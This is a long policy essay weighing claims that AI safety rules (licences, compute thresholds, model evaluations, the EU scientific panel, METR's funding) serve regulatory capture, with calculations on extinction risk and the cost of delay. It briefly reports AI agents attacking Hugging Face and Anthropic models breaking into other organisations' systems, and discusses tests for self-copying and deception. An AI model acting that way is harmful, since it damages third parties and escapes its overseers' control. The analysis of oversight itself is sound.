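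So the charge of capture is strongest against licences and audits, and weakest against the bans that many safety campaigners want. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", and Representative Casar responded to his November essay by renewing the call for a ban (Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*). Amodei's position doesn't settle his motive, because a chief executive who cared only about profit would share it, and so would one who believed, as he says he does, that authoritarian states would keep developing AI if America stopped. But it shows that Anthropic and the campaigners for a ban want different laws.

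### What policy experts expected

Most of the experts interviewed for a 2024 study did not fear the usual kind of capture, in which big companies ask for strict rules to keep small ones out. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews held that January and February with people from government, universities, think tanks and advocacy groups. Most were in the United States, and none worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI. Each interviewee saw a list of ways companies influence policy and said which ones mattered.

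The researchers counted industry influence as capture only if it produced a result that harmed the public, so lobbying for a good law would not count. Most interviewees did not think American AI policy had been captured yet, though many worried about how much influence companies already had. Interviewees named agenda-setting as a means of influence in 15 of the 17 interviews and lobbying or other advocacy in 13.

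Most feared that companies would get weak rules or none. Only three discussed the use of AI policy against competitors, and two played it down. One said companies weren't seeking regulatory barriers because they had not yet made their products commercially successful. The other thought such barriers meant little when a training run costs a billion dollars. But a former congressional staffer described a subtler method, in which a large company gets its existing practices written into law, so that its competitors must match them while it faces no new costs.

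Seventeen interviews can show what informed people worried about, but not how often companies do those things. The researchers found some interviewees through their own contacts, and Wei was a fellow at RAND, which critics of effective altruism may hold against the study. The study's age is a bigger problem. Anthropic has since had two profitable quarters in a row, according to Karpf, so the first reason for playing down regulatory barriers no longer holds. The second still holds, because a laboratory that cannot afford a billion-dollar training run is shut out with or without a licence.

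Later evidence mostly agrees with the interviewees. *AI companies’ policy advocacy (Sep 2025)* judged that every American frontier company opposed strong regulation to some degree, and that all except Anthropic wanted federal law to override state laws. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* reports that researchers who searched news coverage of major AI events for signs of corporate influence found methods like those of the tobacco and oil industries, which are better known for fighting rules than for requesting them. Anthropic has since changed its position. In June 2026 it asked for mandatory tests and a government agency with the power to block models, so the general pattern is a poor guide to what Anthropic wants.

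### Two cases against licensing

From 2013 to 2017, Tom Wheeler chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which oversees more than three million licences to use the radio spectrum. In Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024), he supports a new federal agency and standards for all AI, but opposes licences. By his account, broadcasters originally had to serve the public in return for their licences, for instance by offering a diversity of voices. The industry gradually got those duties weakened until the licences mainly protected the businesses that held them.

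This is unusually good evidence about what can happen after a licensing system begins, because it comes from someone who ran one. But AI might not go the same way, because radio frequencies are scarce and, as Wheeler himself stresses, AI models are not. He expects "pirate AI" built on free open models, like the pirate radio station his officials found in a Brooklyn attic. If pirates can do well, a licence protects its holders less than he fears. He could reply that open models are less powerful, so a licence could shut out law-abiding competitors without stopping criminals.

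Google, Meta and Microsoft give money to Brookings, which says that donations do not influence its findings. The donations are a poor explanation for Wheeler's conclusion, because he argued against a licensing plan that Microsoft's president had endorsed.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in their newsletter, AI Snake Oil, in June 2023 that licences could not keep powerful models from people who would misuse them for long, because training gets cheaper. They thought licences would also concentrate AI in fewer companies, and if thousands of products relied on the same few models, one flaw could affect them all. They preferred strengthening the defences of whatever an attacker might target.

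Their point about cost applies to any fixed level of capability, so it counts most against a threshold that never moves. Their point about concentration is harder to answer, but the market has also become concentrated without licences. Sacks himself says that Anthropic and OpenAI already have a duopoly. Neither their argument nor Wheeler's depends on who staffs the agency or on effective altruists having worked on AI.

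### Gray Swan and SB 1047

A campaigner can also gain personally, as critics accused Dan Hendrycks of doing in 2024. He directs the Center for AI Safety, whose lobbying arm co-sponsored California's SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to hire an independent auditor every year. Hendrycks had also co-founded Gray Swan, which sells tools for testing the safety of AI models, so the law might have brought it customers. After the criticism, he gave up his shares and challenged the venture capitalists who opposed the bill to give up theirs.

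While he held the shares, he had a real conflict of interest, and legislators were entitled to know about it. That does not prove he wanted the bill for the money. He had warned about AI for years before the company existed, and he kept supporting the bill after he gave up his stake. But he gave up the stake under public criticism, so that decision does not show what his motives were beforehand.

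Gray Swan's possible gain was also limited, because SB 1047 applied only to models that cost more than $100 million to train. The company would have had few potential customers and faced competition for them. If audits become compulsory, evaluators as a group will profit, but they won't necessarily belong to the movement. Anthropic's contract with Accenture shows that some of the money will go to ordinary consultancies.

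OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, although the simple theory of capture predicts that large companies would support such a bill. Anthropic asked for changes, and after the legislature made some of them, it said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. One explanation for the opposition is that the bill exempted small competitors, so it gave the large companies little protection. A bill without that exemption would have better tested whether they would accept a burden to keep others out.

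### Sacks against Anthropic

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker. Anthropic has responded to such accusations by noting that laws it supported exempt smaller developers. California's SB 53, for example, puts its heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. This is a strong answer to the claim that Anthropic is trying to crush start-ups, but it doesn't address the congressional staffer's point, because a company could still use such a law against its large competitors.

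In June 2025, four months before Sacks's accusation, Amodei asked for a national rule that would make developers disclose how they test their models. Anthropic already did so, but he said OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar policies (CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*). If he was right, the rule would have given Anthropic little advantage over its main competitors.

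In August 2026 Sacks attacked the plan for a FINRA-style body that would test models before release. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the American motor vehicle offices known for their queues, and said Amodei and Demis Hassabis were behind it. A queue would slow AI down, including at Anthropic and Google, and would favour those two companies only if they got through faster than others. The Trump administration was itself considering such a body, as Claims Journal reported in July, so support for the idea is weak evidence that somebody is working for Anthropic.

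The argument grew sharper after Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress. He gave two reasons. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a swarm of agents might do with greater abilities. He proposed three steps:

- outside evaluators inside every frontier company, with access like an employee's
- agreement among companies in democratic countries on safety standards and on limits to the pace of progress
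- talks with authoritarian governments

Anthropic immediately committed to the first. Amodei wrote that the second would need government support, since some forms of coordination are legally difficult. American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors, and Townhall treats his request for help with it as the best evidence for Sacks's case. The request is equally consistent with wanting to form a cartel and with sincerely wanting to slow down. Companies that wanted to slow down would also need help to coordinate legally, because each would fear losing ground if it slowed down alone.

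In a post on 13 September, Sacks told Amodei and Sam Altman to go ahead and slow down, saying their two companies were the frontier and needed nobody's permission. If they refused, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture" (reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026)). By the end of November Anthropic had postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks and begun trialling a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model to improve the next one (Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026)).

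That is part of what Sacks had asked for, though the delay was only six weeks and smaller research projects continued. The delay did not change his mind. Anthropic was still asking for legislation, and Sacks responded to Amodei's second essay by writing that the capture "could not be more obvious". If Anthropic's critics would read both a refusal and a delay as capture, they cannot learn anything about Anthropic's motives from the test.

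Sacks had accused the companies of wanting an approval process that would replace product liability, and Townhall noted that the September essay did not mention liability. Amodei answered this complaint in his second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he wrote that obeying a safety law should not protect a company from lawsuits, and that states should be free in most areas to go further than Congress. Mowshowitz agrees with him on both points in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. A company seeking protection from lawsuits and state laws would be unlikely to propose this sincerely. Sacks says Anthropic is not sincere, because its lobbyists have been pushing for something else.

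Mowshowitz offers a different rebuttal. If AI companies were spreading fear to get favourable rules, he argues, they would let their worried employees talk about the risk of extinction. He says the companies, and Anthropic especially, instead discourage staff from discussing it, and that the most worried people keep having to resign before they can speak. One of his examples is Robert O'Callahan, who left Google because he did not want to help make AI faster and cheaper.

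This is good evidence that the employees are sincere, since most of them gave up well-paid jobs. It also makes a coordinated scare campaign by the companies less likely. But a company might want its chief executive to warn about AI in general terms and still keep its staff quiet, because an employee who describes a particular danger could frighten customers or help someone suing the company. The resignations are evidence that the employees are what Yandle calls Baptists, but they don't show whether Anthropic expects to profit from the rules it supports.

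Sacks has financial interests of his own. His investments have included SpaceX and Facebook, according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, and SpaceX and Facebook's owner, Meta, now compete with Anthropic in AI. Neither his investments nor Anthropic's profits prove what motivates him or Amodei. The text of the bill that Sacks attributes to Anthropic would be better evidence. If the bill shields companies from lawsuits or overrides stricter state laws, Anthropic's lobbying contradicts Amodei's public position. Most of Sacks's charge fails if the bill keeps liability, state laws and the exemption for smaller developers.

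## Who sets the threshold, and how much judgement does it take?

David Sacks warned that a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would in time cover start-ups, but he assumed that nobody would raise it. Whoever could raise it would help decide which developers the law covers, without ever reading an application. So premise 2, that the gatekeeper must use judgement, applies both to the official who grants or refuses permission and to the people who must pick the number, decide what counts towards it and choose the tests of what a model can do.

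### Calculating training compute

For a standard large language model, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give a short formula for training compute:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the model's weights), and D is the number of tokens (words and pieces of words) in the training text. The 6 is the number of operations each parameter takes part in for every token, about two when the model makes a prediction and about four when the training program works out how to correct it.

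Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens therefore takes 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²), or about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. With 200 billion parameters and the same data, it takes about 1.8 × 10²⁵. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10²⁵, so the smaller model is below it and the larger one is at almost twice the threshold. Both are far below the 10²⁶ that California and New York use. A developer using the same data would need about 1.1 trillion parameters to reach that level.

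Developers can also estimate compute by multiplying the number of chips by the seconds of use, the chip's top speed and the share of that speed they achieve. On the Commission's figures, 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips running at half their top speed would reach 10²⁵ FLOP in about 23 days.

Deciding which computing counts towards the threshold is harder than adding it up. The Commission wants developers to include nearly all the computing that improved the model. If a developer generates 100 private training examples and keeps the best ten, the computing for all 100 counts. But if it trains a large model and uses that model to teach a smaller one, a method called distillation, the large model's training does not count towards the smaller one's total. That may be sensible, since otherwise a tiny model could have an enormous total. It also helps companies that already own a large model, which are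 mostly the leaders.

Estimates need only be accurate to within 30%, so a developer that honestly reports 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP may have used 1.04 × 10²⁵, which is over the threshold.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) list harder cases in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*. A training run may fail halfway and restart from a saved copy, and somebody must decide whether to count the lost work twice. A model may go on learning after its release. A very large model may discover a better design for a small one, which then stays under the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a regulator could settle such questions, but each has several reasonable answers, and two American states might choose different ones. Companies would also have a reason to keep their models just under the threshold, so regulators would have to audit how the models were trained.

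Later stages of training make this more pressing. Almost all the compute once went into pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. By mid-2025, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of the total. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens takes 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pretrain. If the later stages make up a fifth of the total, the total is about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and a regulator who counted only pretraining would miss that the model had passed 10²⁵.

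All these rules leave an official little room for favouritism, because two companies that train the same kind of model with the same compute get the same answer. The people who write the counting rules could still favour one type of company, as the treatment of distillation shows.

### Why the line has to move

If algorithms become three times more efficient each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today will take 10²⁶ ÷ 3², or about 1.1 × 10²⁵, in two years. At six times a year, it will take 10²⁶ ÷ 6², or about 2.8 × 10²⁴. The model would be just above the European line of 10²⁵ in the first case and well below it in the second. A much lower line would only delay this. Today's 10²⁶ model would fall below the 10²⁴ line in MIRI's draft treaty after about four years at the slower rate, or two and a half at the faster one.

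Because computing also gets cheaper, a fixed threshold will over time miss some systems that pose a given level of danger, while also covering developers beyond the few most advanced.

Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on what the rule is for. The AI Act targets models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones, and the Commission says it does not treat this as a fixed level of capability, so the Act's threshold should rise as the frontier advances. A ban on superintelligence needs a threshold that falls, because the dangerous system gets easier to build. If a model alarms everyone in 2026 but ten companies have something better by 2028, whether it still needs supervision depends partly on how much risk people are willing to accept, which is a moral question that no calculation can settle.

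Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, proposes a hard cap of 10²⁷ FLOP in "How to not build AGI", part of *Keep the Future Human*. He would make the cap "adjustable as appropriate" and leave adjustments to the governments of places that host AI systems. He admits that better algorithms might eventually require a lower cap or make the amount of computing largely irrelevant.

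| Line, in FLOP | Rule | What happens above it | Who can move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | MIRI's draft treaty | Nobody may train the model | The American and Chinese governments, or the director-general for 30 days |
| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | The developer must notify the Commission, assess risks and report serious incidents | The Commission |
| 10²⁶ | California's SB 53 | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents | The state legislature |
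| 10²⁷ | Aguirre's proposal | Nobody may train or run the model | Governments that host AI systems |

MIRI and Aguirre both want to prevent superintelligence, but their thresholds differ by a factor of a thousand. The 200-billion-parameter model would be illegal under MIRI's treaty, while Aguirre would allow one that took 55 times as much compute. Critics who expect safety researchers to reach the same answer without coordinating have to explain that gap. The gap also shows how little the science helps in choosing a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan know of no research showing that models above 10²⁶ FLOP are especially likely to be dangerous. SB 1047 used that figure, and the bill's supporters mostly defended it as a rough way to catch the next generation of models.

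### Models that think for longer

A newer problem is that training-compute thresholds don't count the computing a model does when it answers. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, whose results improve when it gets more time to think. The smaller o1-mini could beat many frontier models at programming but almost certainly took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train. Nearly every frontier company had copied the approach by the time Ball and Ramakrishnan wrote, and the two thought run-time computing would contribute about as much to a model's abilities as training compute, at least for a while.

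Their remedy is to regulate companies instead of models. A law might cover any developer that spends more than a set amount on AI research each year, since annual spending is harder to disguise than the size of one training run. Somebody would still have to set the amount. A spending threshold can determine which companies to supervise, but a ban also needs another threshold to define what those companies may not build.

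Aguirre would instead limit how fast a model may run, starting at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. He thinks security features built into chips could enforce this. Some would let a "governor" license a small amount of computing at a time and stop the model by withholding the next permission. That would deal with long reasoning at run time, but it would give whoever controls the permissions far more power than someone who only sets a threshold, because an official could switch off one company's model and leave its rival's running.

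The best defence of compute thresholds is that they are a "first step", as Anderljung and Korinek (2024) call them in *Frontier AI Regulation*, an article for Lawfare. They describe compute as a proxy for capability, which is itself only a proxy for risk, and they expected regulators to keep refining the target. The Commission similarly calls compute an imperfect measure, but one that is easy to estimate and the most suitable for now.

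This defence is convincing when crossing the threshold only means a closer look. The developer of a harmless model above it has to do some paperwork, and a regulator can have a separate power to catch dangerous models below it. The defence is much less convincing for a ban, where a mistake stops useful work or lets a dangerous system through. The Commission's examples include a weather model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP, which its guidelines would leave alone. Under MIRI's treaty, such a model would be right at the threshold for prohibition, and if it went over, its developers would have to persuade the director-general to exempt it.

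### Testing what a model can do

Some supporters of a ban would rather name the dangerous abilities than use the proxy. In *The Problem with Defining an "AGI Ban" by Outcome*, a 2025 post on the LessWrong forum, a lawyer argues that a ban on whatever might cause human extinction is useless, because a court could apply it only after the harm. She also expects companies' lawyers to find ways round a compute cap. Her model is nuclear arms control, which relies on precise quantities such as 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium. For AI she suggests, only as illustrations, thresholds for a system's ability to copy itself without help, gather resources on a large scale or deceive people systematically.

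Two inspectors with good scales will agree on the weight of a lump of plutonium, but they may well disagree about whether a model can copy itself, because each has to devise their own test.

Suppose a law forbids any model that can copy itself onto outside computers without human help. The regulator must choose the test tasks, such as stealing a password, renting a server and moving the model's own weights there, and decide whether the model has to complete all of them or just one. The regulator must also decide which tools and how much time the model gets, whether its safety filters stay on, and what result triggers the ban. Suppose a model succeeds in one attempt out of 20 on average. A rule that bans any model with a success rate above one half would almost certainly allow it. A rule that bans any model that succeeds even once in 20 attempts would have about a 64% chance of catching it.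 With 100 attempts, that chance would rise to more than 99%. Even if a model fails all 20 attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%.

How a model is tested can matter as much as where the threshold is set. Anderljung and Korinek recount that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, had been widely available to researchers for nine months before anyone found that it reasoned better, without retraining, when asked to think step by step. A regulator could have tested the model competently on its release and still had a wrong estimate of its abilities within a year. With o1 and its successors, the result also depends on how much thinking time the tester pays for.

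People can also change open models after the test, including by removing their safety filters. Anderljung and Korinek cite a study in which this took less than $200 of technical resources for one of Meta's models.

In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says it is very difficult to make results informative outside the test settings. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, told NPR she thinks evaluations are getting less accurate as AI systems grow more complex, because systems of several interacting agents add more sources of variation.

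This means an evaluator's beliefs can affect the result even if nobody cheats. An evaluator who is afraid of a model will keep trying new prompts and tools until the model succeeds, while one who wants to release it will stop sooner. A regulator can reduce the difference by fixing and publishing the set-up in advance, but the test may then miss a technique discovered months later. Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that a law could name dangerous properties directly yet, since researchers still disagree about which properties matter and how to measure them. They see gathering evidence on these questions as one of the main jobs of regulation.

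### Who can change the line today

In Europe, the European Commission holds most of these powers. According to its *Article 51* page, it must amend the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art, and may add benchmarks. Either the European Parliament or the Council, where national governments sit, can block these changes. The official text of July 2026 still had the original threshold of 10²⁵, two years after the Act came into force. Leaving the threshold unchanged is also a choice, because cheaper computing brings more developers under the rules each year.

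The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, according to its *Article 52* page, using a list of criteria that it may itself update. The criteria include the amount of training data and the number of registered users. A developer above the threshold can argue that its model is not among the most advanced, but it bears the burden of proof and cannot rely on safety measures. If the Commission plans to reject the argument, it must send a draft decision, let the developer see the file and respond, and then give reasons. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months.

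European officials use a great deal of judgement, but they have to justify it in writing, and the Court of Justice makes the final decision on what the AI Act means. Their decisions also restrict developers less than a licence would, because a developer whose model crosses the threshold takes on extra duties but doesn't need permission to train it.

The scientific panel that advises the Commission is the place to start looking for evidence of premise 3. The Commission appointed its 60 members on 1 June 2026. The panel can warn that a model poses a serious risk or belongs in the higher category. This takes a simple majority, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026). One third of the members can ask the Commission to demand information from a developer, though the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, may refuse.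 The Commission decides whether a warning leads to an investigation and a designation.

The European Commission's list of members includes several people from the AI safety community. Marius Hobbhahn helped found Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and Hjalmar Wijk has worked at METR. Mantas Mazeika is a researcher at Dan Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety (CAIS, 2026). Markus Anderljung has argued for licensing the most advanced models, and he now sits on a body that advises on which models belong in that category.

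Among the people on the list whose background is easy to identify, they are a minority. Most members work in universities. Ten come from ELLIS, a European network of academic AI researchers, by its own count (ELLIS, 2026). The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, is one of three current members from a single centre at the University of Cambridge, which may worry people who object to any close-knit group. No more than three members can share a nationality. If everyone voted, a faction would need 31 votes to issue a warning. The list does not show how many members identify with effective altruism.

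The rules on conflicts of interest mainly guard against influence by AI companies, rather than by a movement. Panel members may not work for or have a contract with an AI provider, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission formalises creation of panel of experts to strengthen AI Office*. In its call for candidates, the European Commission (2025) also asked for public declarations of any interest that might reasonably seem to compromise independence, including close relatives' circumstances. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties had pressed for strictness about companies, as the title of its *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel* suggests. Tech Policy Press' *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel* argued instead that some members could have industry ties if the group as a whole was impartial.

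A researcher whose income comes from grants by a donor worried about AI can comply with the ban on contracts with providers, and may only have to declare the grant. A shared belief isn't a financial interest. Tech Policy Press suggests judging industry ties by whether the panel is impartial as a group, and that test would suit this problem better than stricter rules for each member.

The Commission's permanent staff may matter more than the panel, since they prepare the decisions. In *Is effective altruism's catastrophist risk agenda shaping EU AI enforcement?*, Bertuzzi (2026) writes that many officials in the AI Office's safety unit have links to effective altruism, and that the movement's focus on catastrophe is gaining influence there. He describes it as competing with an older tradition of AI ethics centred on human rights. This is better evidence for premise 3 than most of what American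 critics cite, because these officials help enforce a law already in effect. But it is a journalist's comment that doesn't count the officials involved, and their links are evidence that the movement has access to the office rather than control over it.

California leaves less to officials. SB 53 sets the threshold in the statute at 10²⁶ operations of training compute, the same figure as New York's RAISE Act. It requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions every year, but the legislature decides whether to adopt them. This makes it harder for a few experts to change the threshold quietly, but the threshold may also stay the same while the technology changes, because legislators are busy and have little interest in the subject.

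### Who does the measuring

No law in Britain or the United States lets a third-party evaluator stop a company from building a model. Evaluators have become more important anyway, because Dario Amodei promised in September to bring some of them into Anthropic, and Sam Altman followed. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), the companies now rely on the small groups METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, and most such groups are non-profits.

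Critics attack METR most. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center, led by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, and became independent in 2023 under Beth Barnes, who had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. The Blaze's *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026) adds, citing the New York Post, that Christiano was once Amodei's housemate, that Barnes was close to effective altruism as a student and that several of her staff came from Oxford. The Blaze concludes that METR is less independent than Anthropic claims.

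A more specific criticism of METR concerns its funding. METR relies on donations, and said in August that it had raised $71 million in six months. It accepts no funding from the companies whose models it tests or from their employees, according to El Destape's *Revelan quiénes integran METR, la organización propuesta por Anthropic*, although the companies give it free access to those models. Its donors include Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and Pew Charitable Trusts, none of which is an effective altruist organisation, as well as groups with ties to the movement.

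Substack writer Kevin Bass argues that Anthropic's money reaches METR indirectly. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife moved a stake in Anthropic into a non-profit in 2025, and Bass says their foundations support METR. Protos had not verified his claims, but its article *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* cites a Forbes estimate that the stake was at most 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, that could be worth more than $7 billion.

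Moskovitz replied that the shares are all in his foundation and bring him no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, said the shares had not literally gone to his organisation. These replies address personal enrichment, but a foundation has more to give away when Anthropic does well, so it can still care about the value of its assets. METR's rule against money from AI companies and their employees, as El Destape describes it, would not cover a donor who only owns shares in one. If Bass is right about the donations, METR could also refuse money from large shareholders, or at least publish their holdings beside its reports.

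Bass suspects METR of being too kind to Anthropic, while The Blaze and many conservatives suspect it of exaggerating the danger of AI in general. Both could be true only if METR were lenient with Anthropic and harsh with its rivals. Readers may soon be able to check this by comparing two investigations. METR has reported on how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and in September it agreed to spend eight weeks investigating four incidents in which Anthropic's models broke into other organisations' systems. If it judged similar behaviour more leniently at Anthropic, that would be much better evidence of bias than who used to share a house with whom.

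For now the companies hold most of the power in this relationship, which NPR describes as lopsided because no common rules set out what access evaluators are entitled to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, and two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed it was because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, saying that the three had broken its rules on sensitive information and that it was about to sign contracts with safety assessors. Whoever is right, an evaluator that depends on a company for access has a reason not to upset it, which works against the influence of any fear of AI.

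Public money removes the dependence on donors. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, which answers to ministers, so voters have at least some indirect influence over it. It still has the problem of finding experts with no ties to either the companies or the AI safety community. By licensing private verifiers, the FRONTIER Act would give the American government the choice of evaluators, which the White House accord that the AI companies signed in September leaves to the companies.

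A shared outlook probably affects which dangers evaluators look for more than it affects the scores. People who worry about extinction build tests for self-copying and biological weapons, while people from the human rights tradition Bertuzzi describes would be more likely to test for discrimination or surveillance. Each group could measure honestly and still leave out what the other thinks most important. If the law then set thresholds only for dangers that somebody had learned to measure, whoever designed the first good tests would have influenced the rule before any regulator took office.

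## Does the case for a limit rest on one movement's philosophy?

A movement's beliefs can affect which dangers evaluators look for, but critics such as Shyam Sankar go further and treat the demand for a limit as a product of effective altruism. Three questions help test this claim: must someone share the movement's beliefs to want a limit, do those beliefs determine how strict it should be, and would a government that set no limit be neutral?

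### A 1% chance of killing everyone

About 8.2 billion people are alive. If advanced AI has a 1% chance of killing them all, the expected loss is:

0.01 × 8.2 billion = 82 million lives

The figure of 82 million deaths is an expected loss, which is an average over everything that might happen. On this assumption either everyone dies or nobody does, so the figure is not a forecast of the death toll. The average lets a government compare a small chance of an enormous disaster with the cost of preventing it, and 82 million is more people than die from all causes in a year.

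The calculation counts only people alive today and does not depend on any view about animals, charity or settling other planets. A nationalist who cares only about Americans could do the same calculation and would get an expected loss of about 3.4 million Americans.

People who distrust this kind of multiplication, itself a habit of effective altruists, can reach a similar conclusion from ordinary safety rules. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic writing in a personal capacity, argues in a 2026 essay that a company that might kill everyone should have to prove its safety at least as thoroughly as airlines and nuclear plants do. Other supporters of a ban, such as Des Browne, start from state sovereignty rather than extinction.

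Longtermism matters more when the probability is tiny. At one in a million, the expected number of deaths among people now alive is 8,200, which would hardly justify stopping a technology that might cure diseases. But the philosopher Nick Bostrom estimated in *Astronomical Waste* (2003) that the stars in our region of the universe could support about 10²³ people, and one millionth of that is 10¹⁷. So someone who thinks the danger is one in a million and still wants a ban probably depends on longtermism. The best-known campaigners don't depend on it, because they think the danger is very large.

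The dispute is therefore mostly about the probability, which is a question of fact. Persuasion published a reply to Andrea Miotti by a writer with decades of experience in computing, who thinks the fear of extinction belongs in science fiction. The writer makes four main arguments:

- Intelligence is a judgement, like beauty, and covers many different abilities, so it makes little sense to say that a machine has more of it than a person.
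- Programs have translated instructions into other programs for decades, and AI that writes code is the latest step.
- Almost every process of improvement levels off, so AI cannot keep improving itself without limit.
- AI is likelier to save humanity than destroy it, for instance by helping to design vaccines against new viruses.

The point about levelling off is a good answer to anyone who expects limitless improvement, but improvement could still stop far above human ability. A limit also doesn't need a single scale of intelligence. ControlAI's British draft names particular skills, such as breaking into computer systems. The writer also dismisses the idea that AI systems will develop goals of their own. The attack on Hugging Face makes that idea harder to dismiss, though it was far from an attempt to kill anyone. A vaccine would also have to arrive in time to help.

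A reader persuaded by these arguments might lower the probability of extinction to one in 10,000, which gives an expected loss of 820,000 lives. The writer rejects the extinction argument completely and doesn't offer a number, but still wants independent experts to "monitor, test, and approve" at least the more powerful systems, which is close to licensing. So a person can want AI systems to need expert approval without sharing effective altruists' philosophy or fears.

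### How much delay is worth it?

The expected loss covers only the danger of AI, and a limit also delays its benefits. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, each year of delay costs 30 million lives. Delay also gives researchers time to make AI safer, and the two effects balance when:

cut in extinction risk × 8.2 billion = 30 million

To save as many lives as it loses, a year's delay must lower the risk by 30 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.37 percentage points. A delay that lowers the risk from 10% to 9.5% therefore saves more lives than it loses, while one that lowers it only to 9.8% saves fewer.

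So how fast the risk falls matters more than how high it is, although the size of the risk limits how long a delay can be worthwhile. If the risk is 1%, a delay can save at most 82 million expected lives. If each year of delay loses 30 million lives, the delay must be shorter than three years to be worthwhile. A 20% risk could justify a delay of up to about 55 years.

Longtermists get a very different answer. In 2003 Bostrom calculated that cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity could use them for a billion years, raising the chance of getting there by one percentage point would be worth 1% of that time, or 10 million years. A one-year delay then breaks even if it cuts the risk by 0.0000001 percentage points, less than one three-millionth of the figure for people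 now alive.

That gap is misleading because it was calculated as if nothing else could destroy humanity during the delay. Carlsmith uses 0.1% a year for the risk of a catastrophe from other causes, such as nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If safe AI would remove that risk, a longtermist should accept a year's delay only if it cuts the risk from AI by at least 0.1 percentage points. The other catastrophes would also kill people now alive, so including them raises the first answer from 0.37 to 0.47 percentage points. The two philosophies' answers then differ by less than a factor of five.

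| Who counts | What a year's delay costs | Cut in AI extinction risk that justifies it |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | A tenth of the year's deaths | 0.07 percentage points |
| People now alive | Half of the year's deaths | 0.37 |
| People now alive | All of the year's deaths | 0.73 |
| People now alive | Half of the year's deaths, plus a 0.1% risk of another catastrophe | 0.47 |
| Everyone who might ever live | One year of a very long future | 0.0000001 |
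| Everyone who might ever live | A 0.1% risk of another catastrophe | 0.1 |

Different assumptions about how much AI would improve medicine change the answer tenfold, which is more than the philosophical disagreement changes it once other catastrophes are included. But nobody can measure the 0.1% figure, and a longtermist who thinks it is much lower should accept much more delay.

Carlsmith does a similar calculation and concludes that delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point a year. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for several years, though perhaps not for decades. He also criticises campaigners who would stop AI over a risk of 1% or less without asking how fast that risk is falling, or who would wait for something like a formal proof of safety.

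### Bostrom's case for a short delay

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), counting only people now alive. He compares building a superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal disease, since everyone alive will eventually die without it. He assumes that people have 40 years left on average, and that a safe superintelligence would raise this to about 1,400 by keeping everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If the only choices are to launch now or never, launching gives people more years on average as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97%.

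A choice between now and never leaves out the option of waiting, so he also works out the best length of delay:

t = (1/r) × ln[p(m₀ + r) ÷ (m₀ − m₁)]

Here p is the extinction risk of launching today, and r is the rate at which safety research reduces it. He sets the yearly chance of dying at 1/40 before superintelligence (m₀) and 1/1,400 afterwards (m₁). If the formula gives a negative number, the best time to launch is now.

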